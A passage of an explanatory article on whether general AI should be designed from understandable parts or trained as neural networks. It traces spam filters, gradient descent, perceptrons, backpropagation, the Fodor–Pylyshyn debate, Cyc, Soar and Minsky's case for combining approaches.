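# Designing artificial minds or growing them from neural networks: the debate over how to reach general intelligence

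## What it means to program a mind or to train one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of a machine to learn and carry out the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers have tried to reach it in two broad ways. Some design a mind from parts whose function they choose and can explain, such as a store of facts, rules for drawing conclusions from it, and a planner that turns the conclusions into actions. Others set up a neural network, an objective and a large body of data, and an automatic training procedure determines the network's inner workings. The chatbots and software agents of the 2020s were made by training. Specialists still disagree about whether training can lead all the way to general intelligence, and about whether anyone should want it to.

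### A spam filter written by hand, and one learned from examples

A spam filter is a small example of the difference between programming and training. In *A Plan for Spam*, Paul Graham (2002) described building one both ways. He first spent about six months writing software that looked for particular features of junk mail. Even a simple rule, flagging every message with the word "click", caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the good mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and each time he made the filter stricter it rejected more legitimate messages, which he considered far worse than letting some spam through.

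Then he tried statistics. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones and had a program count how often each word occurred in each pile. From the counts it worked out, for each word, the probability that a message containing it is spam:

p = (b / number of spams) ÷ (b / number of spams + 2g / number of good mails)

Here b is the word's count in the spam and g is its count in the good mail. For a new message, the program picks the fifteen words whose spam probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines those probabilities using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for pooling evidence. In Graham's mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. A message with both words and no other evidence has a spam probability of (0.97 × 0.99) ÷ (0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01), or 99.97%.

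This filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no good mail. Those figures come from one man's inbox, and Graham gives no matching totals for his complete hand-written filter, so they do not measure the gap between the methods exactly. The word list shows the difference more clearly. In it, "ff0000", the web code for bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term, and Graham had never thought of writing a rule for it. When spammers began to misspell words to get past filters, the statistical filter needed only new examples, not the new rules that a hand-written filter required.

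### Networks, parameters and gradient descent

Graham's program learned one number per word, by counting. A neural network holds many more numbers, and most have no such obvious meaning. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming into it by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum, slightly transformed, to the next layer. Researchers call the adjustable numbers parameters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image-processing network whose first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. The edge detectors form during training, without anyone coding them.

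Training needs a formula that scores the network's output, called the objective, and a method for improving the score. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A network with a single weight is enough to show how one step works.

- The weight is 0.5 and the input is 2, so the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The target is 3.
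- The objective is the squared error: (1 − 3)² = 4.
- The gradient is the slope of the error as the weight changes: 2 × input × (output − target) = 2 × 2 × (−2) = −8. The minus sign means that raising the weight lowers the error.
- A learning rate of 0.1, which the programmer picks, sets the size of the step. The new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3.
- The output is now 2.6 and the error (2.6 − 3)² = 0.16.

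A second step brings the weight to 1.46 and the error to 0.0064, and further steps approach 1.5, where the error is zero. Training a large network follows the same procedure, but adjusts billions of weights at once and uses an enormous number of examples.

A programmer wrote the rule for changing the weight, but no programmer chose the value 1.3. This hardly matters with one weight, whose purpose anyone can see, but it matters a great deal with billions. Gyges makes roughly this distinction in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, arguing that people understand the network's mathematics, training procedure and objective, because they had to write all three down, but do not deeply understand the end result. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) likewise describes the strategies that the company's models learn as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

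### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model is a network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of documents. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but has no particular tendency to answer questions or follow instructions.

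Post-training usually begins with imitation, in which developers train the model further on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a reward or a penalty, and the parameters are adjusted to make well-rewarded kinds of answer more likely. The rewards can reflect which answers people prefer, or they can come from a program that checks the answer, which works well for mathematics and computer code. These stages can repeat. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes the process for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for step-by-step reasoning, as imitation, reinforcement, a second round of imitation using the model's own best outputs, and reinforcement again.

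The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers to publish the whole process, which it did for its Olmo 3 models, the larger of which has 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens, with two short follow-up stages, took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9. They estimate the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 an hour for each of 1,024 specialised chips. They also say that the theory of post-training, particularly reinforcement learning, is less developed, so they ran each stage several times with different settings to see what worked.

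Training can produce skills that nobody set out to teach. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalled an example from the time of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Dario Amodei* in early 2026. Given a list of house sizes and prices, a model trained only to continue text would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line through the data. It did this badly, but no one had written code for fitting lines. Researchers call such a skill emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it.

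### Between the two ends

In practice, programming a mind and training one are two ends of a range, though people on both sides of the debate often talk as if they were opposites. A developer can design the objective, the learning rule, the architecture (the fixed plan of which parts a system has and how they connect) or the knowledge itself, or leave any of these partly to an automatic procedure.

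SpamAssassin, a long-running open-source spam filter, is mostly designed but partly trained. People wrote its rules, but training sets how many points each rule is worth. A message's total points determine whether it counts as spam. According to Apache SpamAssassin's documentation, early versions set the points with a genetic algorithm, which improves settings through mutation and selection, and since version 3.0.0 a one-unit neural network has set them by gradient descent. Apache notes elsewhere that some of the rules report the result of a learned filter.

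Graham's statistical filter relies more on training, since its word statistics came entirely from the mail. But Graham chose the formula and set several of its constants by trial and error. One of them, the 2 in the formula, doubles the counts from good mail to make the filter less likely to throw out legitimate messages. Gmail's filter relies on training even more. It is a trained network of the same general type as a language model, but people's design decisions still make a large difference to it. Google (2023) reported that replacing the component that turns written characters into numbers for the network raised the share of spam detected by 38% and cut false alarms by 19.4%.

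Building a large language model also involves many such decisions. The Olmo 3 team chose the mix of web pages, academic papers and code, the way to split text into tokens, and a schedule on which the learning rate climbs for 2,000 steps and then declines. To keep the computation manageable, they also limited each token in three out of every four layers to drawing on a window of 4,096 tokens. Choices like these are called "inductive biases", a term that *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) uses for whatever encourages a learning algorithm to favour solutions with certain properties. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) points out that the standard building blocks of neural networks carry them. For example, a common block for image processing applies the same weights at every position in the picture. Because of this choice,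 which designers make before training rather than leaving it to be learned from the data, a network trained on cats in the left-hand corner can also recognise one on the right.

The two sides still disagree about how much of a mind its makers should specify, and which parts. In most of Olmo 3's layers, a window limits how much earlier text a token can draw on directly. The window does not determine what the network does with that text, and the engineers who put it there could not have said what that would be. Someone who wants to design a mind would specify that too, for example by having one module store beliefs and another check them for contradictions.

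### Hoping, or betting on a trend

The laboratories describe the trained route differently from critics, who often call it piling up more neurons and data and hoping that intelligence emerges. Amodei told Patel that he has held the same hypothesis since 2017, when he wrote it up as "The Big Blob of Compute". Under this hypothesis, clever new methods matter little and about seven things matter a lot: the amount of computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical matters of numerical stability. He said that when he first saw the trend in 2019, he gave it about a 50% chance of going all the way. By early 2026 he saw a 90% chance of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

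This trend is a set of scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a network's error from its size, its data and the computation used to train it. Amodei writes in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that they have "over a decade of empirical evidence behind them". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, and that the gains are "continuous and predictable". On a logarithmic curve, each equal gain requires multiplying the resources again. This helps to explain the scale of investment by developers, whom Bengio and colleagues describe as "betting" and who, they note, have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres.

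The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes the conclusion drawn from the curve. In Fortune (2025), he repeated an argument he first made in 2022, that the scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as deep comprehension, and that they are not universal laws like gravity. Patel raised a narrower objection with Amodei, that pretraining had public curves across many orders of magnitude of computation, but no publicly known law covered reinforcement learning. Amodei replied that companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic finds the same on a wide variety of other tasks.

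The laboratories had measured a trend before they committed most of the money, so "hoping" understates their case. Marcus is right, though, that the trend is in prediction error and test scores, and that no formula leads from those to general intelligence. The laboratories are betting that these improvements will lead there anyway. Marcus has nicknamed this hypothesis "Scaling-Uber-Alles", a name he admits is not entirely fair, but he calls it "fair game" to pursue while nobody knows how to match the flexibility of human intelligence.

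### Three questions in one argument

People arguing about the two routes tend to conflate three questions: which route produces general intelligence, whether anyone has to understand intelligence before building it, and which route produces safer machines. Answering one does not settle the others, and people combine the answers in different ways.

The entrepreneur Peter Voss, in *All you need for Intelligence is... What?*, thinks that current systems are on a "dead-end path" and that designed architectures with a more solid theoretical foundation will reach real intelligence sooner. Holly Elmore, in *AI is found, not designed*, is at least as critical of training, but because she thinks it works. She argues that engineers build a search through all the possible settings of a network, and that this search may well turn up highly capable minds whose abilities nobody knows beforehand. Amodei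 also thinks training works, and he takes the dangers seriously enough to propose compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release. Unlike Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, he runs a company that builds these models.

Elmore says natural selection is basically the same process as gradient descent, a local search that keeps small improvements. Natural selection produced human minds without understanding anything, so understanding a mind cannot be strictly necessary for making one. This leaves open whether gradient descent can do the same with the data and computers that people actually have. Amodei grants that a network starts from random weights and needs trillions of tokens, whereas a child is born with a brain that evolution has already organised.

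Intelligence may still be possible to understand. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* argues that it is, in principle, though researchers are still far from understanding it. The piece is an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligent AI built by present methods would be catastrophic. Someone can accept its argument and still expect machines to become intelligent long before anyone can explain how. Gyges observes that people use car engines and medicines they do not fully understand, but adds that with AI this lack of understanding makes it much harder to verify that a model will do what its makers want.

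The main reason to expect designed machines to be safer is that people can understand them, but people don't always understand what they design. Graham complained that nobody, including the developer, could say what a SpamAssassin score meant, or how many points the word "sex" should be worth. The probabilities his own filter learned had a definite meaning because each belonged to one word, an advantage that a network with 32 billion parameters lacks. A program that everyone understands can also do the wrong thing. The "click" rule is one line that anyone can follow, but it discards about twelve good messages in every thousand.

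## Programmed knowledge and trained networks, 1950 to the 2000s

The choice between programming a mind and training one is nearly as old as the electronic computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed this choice in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he proposed testing a machine by whether it could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to do this well. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people could finish in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", so he wanted a faster method.

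Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because then the program would be short. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change likely to fix it.

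Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, much as reinforcement learning does now. Turing had taught one simple child machine "a few things", but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He argued that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the number given limits how much information the pupil can receive, so the pupil also needs a language for receiving instructions. Turing was willing to build in a complete system of logic so that the machine could act on them. A machine that stores "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true" can derive the instruction to do its homework and begin.

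A child machine could therefore include a great deal of design, and Turing did not ask people to choose between designing and teaching. (The two approaches he said should both be tried, in his closing remark, were starting with chess and starting with sense organs and spoken English.) But he did see a drawback to teaching. The teacher of a learning machine, he wrote, "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas someone running an ordinary computation aims to know the machine's state at every moment.

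Research soon split into two traditions. In symbolic AI, researchers built programs that apply written rules to explicit statements. An early example was the Logic Theorist (1956), by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. In connectionism, researchers tried to produce intelligence by training networks of simple units.

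### The perceptron and exclusive-or

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the best-known early network in *The Perceptron* (1958). Sensory cells fed a layer of "association units" through fixed, largely random connections, and training adjusted only the weights connecting those units to an output. The New York Times reported that the US Navy, which funded the work, expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

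The learning rule is much more modest. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the output is 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0, and otherwise it is 0. The number b, called the bias, sets how easily the unit switches on. After each example, the rule makes these changes:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + (target − output) × xᵢ

new b = old b + (target − output)

When the output is right, the difference is zero and nothing changes. Suppose the perceptron has to learn "or", which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and that all three numbers start at zero. Four corrections are enough:

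| Input (x₁, x₂) | Target | Output | w₁, w₂, b after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

With the final numbers, the unit gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. If any setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, the rule will reach such a setting after a finite number of corrections, a guarantee that modern networks lack. Albert Novikoff proved in 1962 that the rule makes at most (R/γ)² corrections. Here R is the length of the longest input vector and γ is the distance from the dividing plane to the nearest example, with the bias treated as a weight on an extra input that is always 1.

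The guarantee is worthless when no such setting exists. Exclusive-or, or XOR, is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. To compute it, a single unit would have to satisfy four inequalities:

1. For (0, 0), the output must be 0, so b ≤ 0.
2. For (1, 0), the output must be 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
3. For (0, 1), the output must be 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
4. For (1, 1), the output must be 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

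Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and fourth gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These cannot both be true, so no weights work, however long the training lasts.

An extra layer solves the problem. Let one hidden unit compute "or", switching on when x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0, and another compute "and", switching on when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0. The output unit switches on when "or" minus "and" minus 0.5 is greater than 0:

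| x₁, x₂ | "Or" unit | "And" unit | Final sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

A person chose these weights, though, knowing what each hidden unit was for. Rosenblatt's rule could not have found them, because it needs a target for every unit it trains, and the examples give targets only for the output.

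### What Minsky and Papert proved

*Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, is mostly about what a perceptron can compute about a whole picture when each association unit receives input from only part of it. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can determine whether a picture has an odd number of black squares only if at least one association unit receives input from every square. Popular histories say they killed off neural networks by pointing out the narrower problem with exclusive-or, which is the same task with only two squares.

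They also proved that a perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is in one piece if each of its units receives input from only a small patch. The proof reaches the same contradiction as the four inequalities, using four long figures that differ only at their left and right ends. The first figure is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins them, but changing both leaves two pieces again. No unit covers both ends, so if each change alone raises the weighted sum above the threshold, both together must raise it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as being in one piece.

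None of this applies to networks with several trained layers. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can carry out logical calculations of any finite size. Minsky and Papert had only what they called an intuitive judgment that extending training to several layers would prove "sterile", and they said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem.

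Minsky later played down the book's influence. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (Minsky, 1990), he wrote that symbolic programs advanced so quickly in the 1960s that they outclassed networks, which also needed more computation and memory than anyone had. He was hardly neutral, but he was plainly right about the limits of computers at the time.

### Training the hidden layers

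Backpropagation overturned the judgment. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known with *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (1986). They replaced the perceptron's abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Gradient descent has no slope to follow with a threshold, because a small change in a weight usually changes nothing. The smooth curve gives every weight some effect on the error, and calculus can be used to find the size of that effect.

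Take a network with inputs xᵢ, hidden units hⱼ and one output o, whose target is t. The weights into the hidden units are wⱼᵢ, the weights from them to the output are vⱼ, and the error is ½(o − t)². The calculation starts at the output and works backwards:

- The output's error signal is δ = (o − t) × o(1 − o), where o(1 − o) is the slope of the curve at that point.
- The slope of the error for the weight vⱼ is δ × hⱼ.
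- The error signal for hidden unit j is δⱼ = δ × vⱼ × hⱼ(1 − hⱼ).
- The slope of the error for the weight wⱼᵢ is δⱼ × xᵢ.

The third line is the step Rosenblatt lacked. It assigns each hidden unit a share of the error according to how strongly that unit affects the output, so nobody has to specify what the unit should do. Adding layers only means repeating the third and fourth lines. Parts of the idea predate 1986. Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying way of computing derivatives in 1970, and Paul Werbos had discussed applying it to networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis.

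Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams also looked at what the hidden units had learned. They trained a network on the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian, by giving it a person and a relationship, such as "father", and asking for the other person. The input gave each person a separate unit and carried no information about age or descent. After training, some hidden units still represented a person's generation, nationality or branch of the family. The three researchers admitted that gradient descent might get stuck at a setting where every small change increases the error, so their method lacked the perceptron's guarantee of finding a solution if one existed.

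By the late 1990s the method was in commercial use. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), Yann LeCun and colleagues described a network-based system that read several million bank cheques a day. Reading handwriting is a long way from thinking, however, and two philosophers of mind had already argued that networks were the wrong kind of system to explain thought.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

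Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published the argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). It goes roughly as follows.

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Nobody has one ability without the other.
2. Something so regular is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain why it holds.
3. Symbolic systems explain it. They build both thoughts from the same parts, "John", "loves" and "the girl", with rules that depend on how the parts fit together. A system that can build one can build the other.
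4. Nothing in the nature of a network has the same consequence. One unit could stand for "John loves the girl" with no unit for the reverse, and a network could learn either without the other.
5. Someone could arrange a network so that it does have reusable parts and rules that respond to their arrangement. But this network would be a symbolic system that happens to run on units and weights, as a program happens to run on transistors.

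They concluded that connectionism either fails to explain thought or describes only the hardware that a symbolic mind runs on.

Most replies have addressed the fourth premise, but the argument also depends heavily on the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn require systematic thought to follow from a system's basic design, so a network that only acquires it does not qualify. Kenneth Aizawa has objected that symbolic systems do not meet this standard either, since a programmer can easily write one that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects the reverse. The standard also suits psychology better than engineering. If gradient descent can find the arrangement in the fifth premise without anyone specifying it, training will have produced a mind, even if Fodor and Pylyshyn can call that mind symbolic.

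Paul Smolensky rejected the claim that neural networks must either fail as models of thought or merely serve as hardware for symbolic programs. In a 1988 reply and in *Tensor Product Variable Binding* (1990), he showed how a network's activity can represent the parts of a sentence without dedicating any unit to a single part. Each word and each role in the sentence is represented by a list of numbers. The network binds a word to a role by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, which produces a grid. It then adds the grids together to represent the whole sentence.

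Let "John" be (1, 2), "girl" (3, 1), the role of lover (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved one (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each number in "John" by the lover role gives a grid with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6). Doing the same with "girl" and the loved-one role gives rows (2.4, −1.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The sum of the two grids, with rows (3, −1) and (2, 1), represents "John loves the girl". Each number in the sum mixes a part from "John" with a part from "girl", but multiplying the rows by the lover role recovers "John": 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. "The girl loves John" would give a different grid from the same four lists.

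Smolensky took this to mean that symbols approximately describe what the network does, as temperature approximately describes the molecules of a gas. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that parts which can only be recovered from a pattern cannot cause anything, while the symbols in a symbolic system can. They added that a network need not use such patterns. This second objection holds, because Smolensky showed that a network can be systematic but left open whether training would make it so.

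### Testing networks on new combinations

Experiments could settle that, and for a long time the results supported Fodor and Pylyshyn. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn simple commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into two jumps. When they split the 20,910 commands at random between training and testing, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. In another test, they trained the networks on "jump" by itself and on the other verbs in every sort of combination, such as "walk twice" or "run left". The best network then got 1.2% of the new combinations with "jump" right, whereas anyone who knows what "twice" means would get them all.

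Two later papers reported better results on the same commands. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues gave a language model 14 worked examples that broke commands into simpler ones. It scored above 99%, even on the test with longer action sequences than the examples, where ordinary step-by-step prompting scored 16%. But people had supplied the method of breaking up a command. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023), Lake and Baroni instead trained an ordinary network to combine words. They gave it thousands of small tasks in which the words kept changing their meanings, so memorising a word didn't help. On a task with invented words, people gave the systematic answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. The network still failed when the answers were longer than any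 it had practised.

*Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (2025), by Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug, found that standard networks learned to combine familiar parts in new ways without special lessons, once the data and the network were large enough and the training examples covered enough of the possible combinations. When a network succeeded, a simple linear calculation could read the parts of each task out of its hidden units, much as "John" can be read out of Smolensky's grid.

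Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a neural network does not think systematically by default. But training can teach it to, so their point is now a much weaker argument against trained networks. The question now is what data a network needs to learn this from, and how much.

### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

The largest test of the design approach began in 1984, when Doug Lenat started the Cyc project at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Commercial AI in those years meant expert systems, which applied a few hundred if-then rules to a narrow subject such as diagnosing infections. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) blamed the brittleness of these systems on a lack of common sense. They meant the knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume their readers already have, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once.

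Lenat's earlier program Eurisko stopped making discoveries once it had used up its stock of rules, and he concluded that a program learns only at the edge of what it already knows. The only solution, he thought, was to "prime the pump" (Lenat, 1995) by writing a million axioms by hand, after which Cyc would learn by reading.

The team's 1985 plan was to encode one encyclopedia article of each of about 400 kinds, and then the rest of a one-volume encyclopedia of 30,000 articles. At a paragraph per person per day, this came to about 150 person-years, spread over a decade. The short article on coke, the fuel, for example, describes a hard, grey, porous substance used to extract metal from ore. It does not mention that half a piece of coke is still coke, that a fuel gets used up, or that nobody would run a furnace unless the metal were worth more than the ore and the coke. The team wrote all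 this down as well. At that stage each article needed dozens of new common-sense entries, but Lenat and colleagues predicted that after a few thousand articles the rate would fall to one new entry for every ten articles.

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Gary Marcus illustrated Cyc's reasoning with the question of whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc has rules saying that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that a loved one's accomplishment makes people happy, and that happy people smile. It assumes that the person is not smiling, combines this with the rules two at a time, and reaches a contradiction after about half a dozen steps. These steps explain the conclusion, and anyone can check them. The conclusion can still be wrong, because a rule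 such as "people love their children" has exceptions. Cyc therefore treats nearly all of its rules as true by default and weighs the arguments for and against a conclusion.

Combining rules becomes very slow when there are millions of them. In the Computer History Museum's *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting* (2018), Lenat said that even with a thousand rules, a carelessly designed system would take until "roughly the heat death of the universe" to find a hundred-step proof. He gave up on making the whole collection consistent and divided it into contexts that were each more or less consistent. His staff also wrote more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs. In 2010 they switched off the most general one because the system ran faster without it.

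In 1983 Newell, Minsky and the computer scientist Alan Kay each estimated, by different methods, that common sense amounts to about a million rules. Lenat said in 2018 that all three estimates were too low by a factor of ten, and that he might never have started had he known. By then Cyc had about 25 million rules and 1.5 million terms, and had cost about $200 million, or $8 a rule. A staff of 65, mostly with doctorates in philosophy, was still adding to it. Liu's essay on the project's history, *Cyc*, gives final totals of 30 million rules and 2,000 person-years, more than thirteen times the effort originally planned.

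Most of this money came from customers, which suggests that Cyc had some practical use. The main customers were US defence and intelligence agencies from about 1996 to 2012, and companies after that. Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, used Cyc to search patient records. Clinical questions can be long and convoluted, and the answers may be scattered across databases from different departments and decades (Lenat et al., 2010). Lenat later said that 95% of the rules Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions had been written before the project began. This is some of the best evidence that general knowledge, once written down, carries over to new work. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports a smaller example. Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing because an organisational chart showed that two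 people had once sat next to each other, from which it inferred that they knew each other.

But Cyc never reached the point of learning mainly by reading. In 1990 Lenat and Ramanathan Guha expected it to be ready to do so around 1995, and in 2001 Lenat again thought it was nearly ready. In 2016 he spoke of "the doneness of Cyc", although people were still typing in the rules. The 1985 plan had also proposed measuring how much existing AI programs improved when connected to Cyc. Ernest Davis and Marcus, who are sympathetic to the approach, wrote in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contains or can do. Its makers never entered it in the public tests that other AI researchers use.

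Lenat died in 2023. Cyc was meant to make specialised business software obsolete, but it became software of that kind. Cycorp's *The Next Generation of Enterprise AI* shows that the company still sells Cyc as "Machine Reasoning AI", chiefly for hospital billing, staffing and disputes with insurers, and claims more than 200 hospitals as users.

People have drawn different lessons from Cyc. Liu concludes that it failed to reach "intellectual maturity" and that the company's secrecy made matters worse. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, says the goal of getting machines to represent and reason about common sense still has to be met, though he was judging by the language models of 2023. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World with Logic*, emphasizes building frameworks that go beyond logic alone. Years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson had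 defended Cyc for betting on sheer quantity of knowledge.

Cyc had a fair trial over forty years, and it is strong evidence against designing a mind by writing down what it knows, rule by rule, until it can learn for itself. It is much weaker evidence against designs in which people specify how a mind works and leave it to acquire the knowledge.

### Soar and learning from one's own reasoning

Soar was a design of that kind. It is a cognitive architecture, a plan for a whole mind with separate parts for functions such as memory and decision. John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began it in the early 1980s and described it in *SOAR: An Architecture for General Intelligence* (1987). They wanted one small set of mechanisms to handle every task.

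Soar's long-term knowledge consists of production rules, each with a condition and an action. A working memory holds the current situation. On every cycle, all the rules whose conditions match it fire together. Some propose a next step and others rate the proposed steps, and a fixed procedure then picks one. If the rules don't settle the choice, Soar reaches an impasse. It then sets a new goal of resolving the impasse and works on that goal with the same machinery, which can lead to further impasses within the first.

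Suppose the task is to build a tower with block A on B and B on C. At the start, A and B are on the table and C is on A. Soar's rules propose moving C to the table, C onto B, or B onto C, but no rule ranks one move above the others, so Soar simulates each one. Moving B onto C puts B in its place on C but buries A under two blocks. Soar chooses to move C to the table because the tower can then be finished in two more moves.

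Soar then learns from the choice through a process called chunking. It traces which facts about the original situation led to the choice and writes a new rule with those facts as its condition. Here the rule would be something like "if the block that belongs at the bottom of the tower is on top of another block you need to move, prefer putting the upper block on the table." The next time this situation arises, the rule fires at once and there is no impasse. A person can read the new rule, unlike a weight in a neural network.

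Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom showed the same mechanisms working on puzzles, simple games and part of the job of R1, a well-known expert system that configured computers to customers' orders. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell proposed Soar as a candidate for a single theory of human thought. Soar's most impressive practical result was TacAir-Soar, a simulated pilot that flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft in a 48-hour US military exercise in 1997, a total of 722 missions. Randolph Jones, Laird and colleagues report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (1999) that it had more than 5,200 rules, which the team wrote by hand with help from experts on air combat.

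Cyc had the same bottleneck. Chunking makes Soar faster at what it could already work out, but a rule drawn from Soar's own reasoning can't contain a fact about aeroplanes that wasn't already in its memory. In 1990, Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom also found that some rules learned through chunking took so long to match against working memory that they slowed the whole system down.

Laird's group later added reinforcement learning and memories for facts and past events to Soar, and one version has learned roughly 60 puzzles and games from a person's instructions in restricted English. Researchers still use Soar. It has shown that a mind designed from a few understandable parts can handle many different tasks, but its developers have not found a way for it to acquire the knowledge for those tasks on the scale that people do.

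### Minsky's case for using both

By 1990 each tradition was good at something the other did badly. Minsky, whose essay AI Magazine reprinted in 1991, thought that asking which was better was "simply a wrong question". Symbolic programs could plan, search and keep track of goals within goals, but they broke down wherever rules had exceptions. When an expert system failed, its programmer added another rule, and each new rule was more likely than the last to interfere with the others. Networks coped well with noisy and incomplete patterns, but they were poor at breaking a problem into parts because they had no short-term memory to hold one part while working on another.

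He thought both groups had made the mistake of wanting intelligence to follow from a few simple assumptions, as in physics, when biology was the better model. He saw the brain as a collection of specialised systems that evolution assembled over hundreds of millions of years. On hearing "Mary gave Jack the book", a person may picture the scene, feel the movement of handing something over, recall how giving usually goes and wonder about Mary's motives. If one way of representing the sentence fails, the person can switch to another. So a machine would need many kinds of representation, some symbolic and some connectionist, and something to manage them.

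Minsky was too pessimistic about networks. He wrote that a trained network can do only what it has learned to do, and that making it do something else would generally mean changing all its weights. Language models today translate, write code and answer medical questions with the same weights. But he was right that even a network with "as little architectural structure as possible" has inductive biases.

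The weak point of Minsky's proposal was the mechanism for coordinating the different representations. For this he referred readers to his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), where he called the coordinating parts "polynemes", "micronemes" and "paranomes". He described them as hypothetical and said that the field would first have to learn how to design networks that allow internal management. Today's neurosymbolic systems, which connect trained networks to written rules or to proof checkers, are narrower versions of his proposal.

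## The demand to understand intelligence before building it, 2001 to 2008

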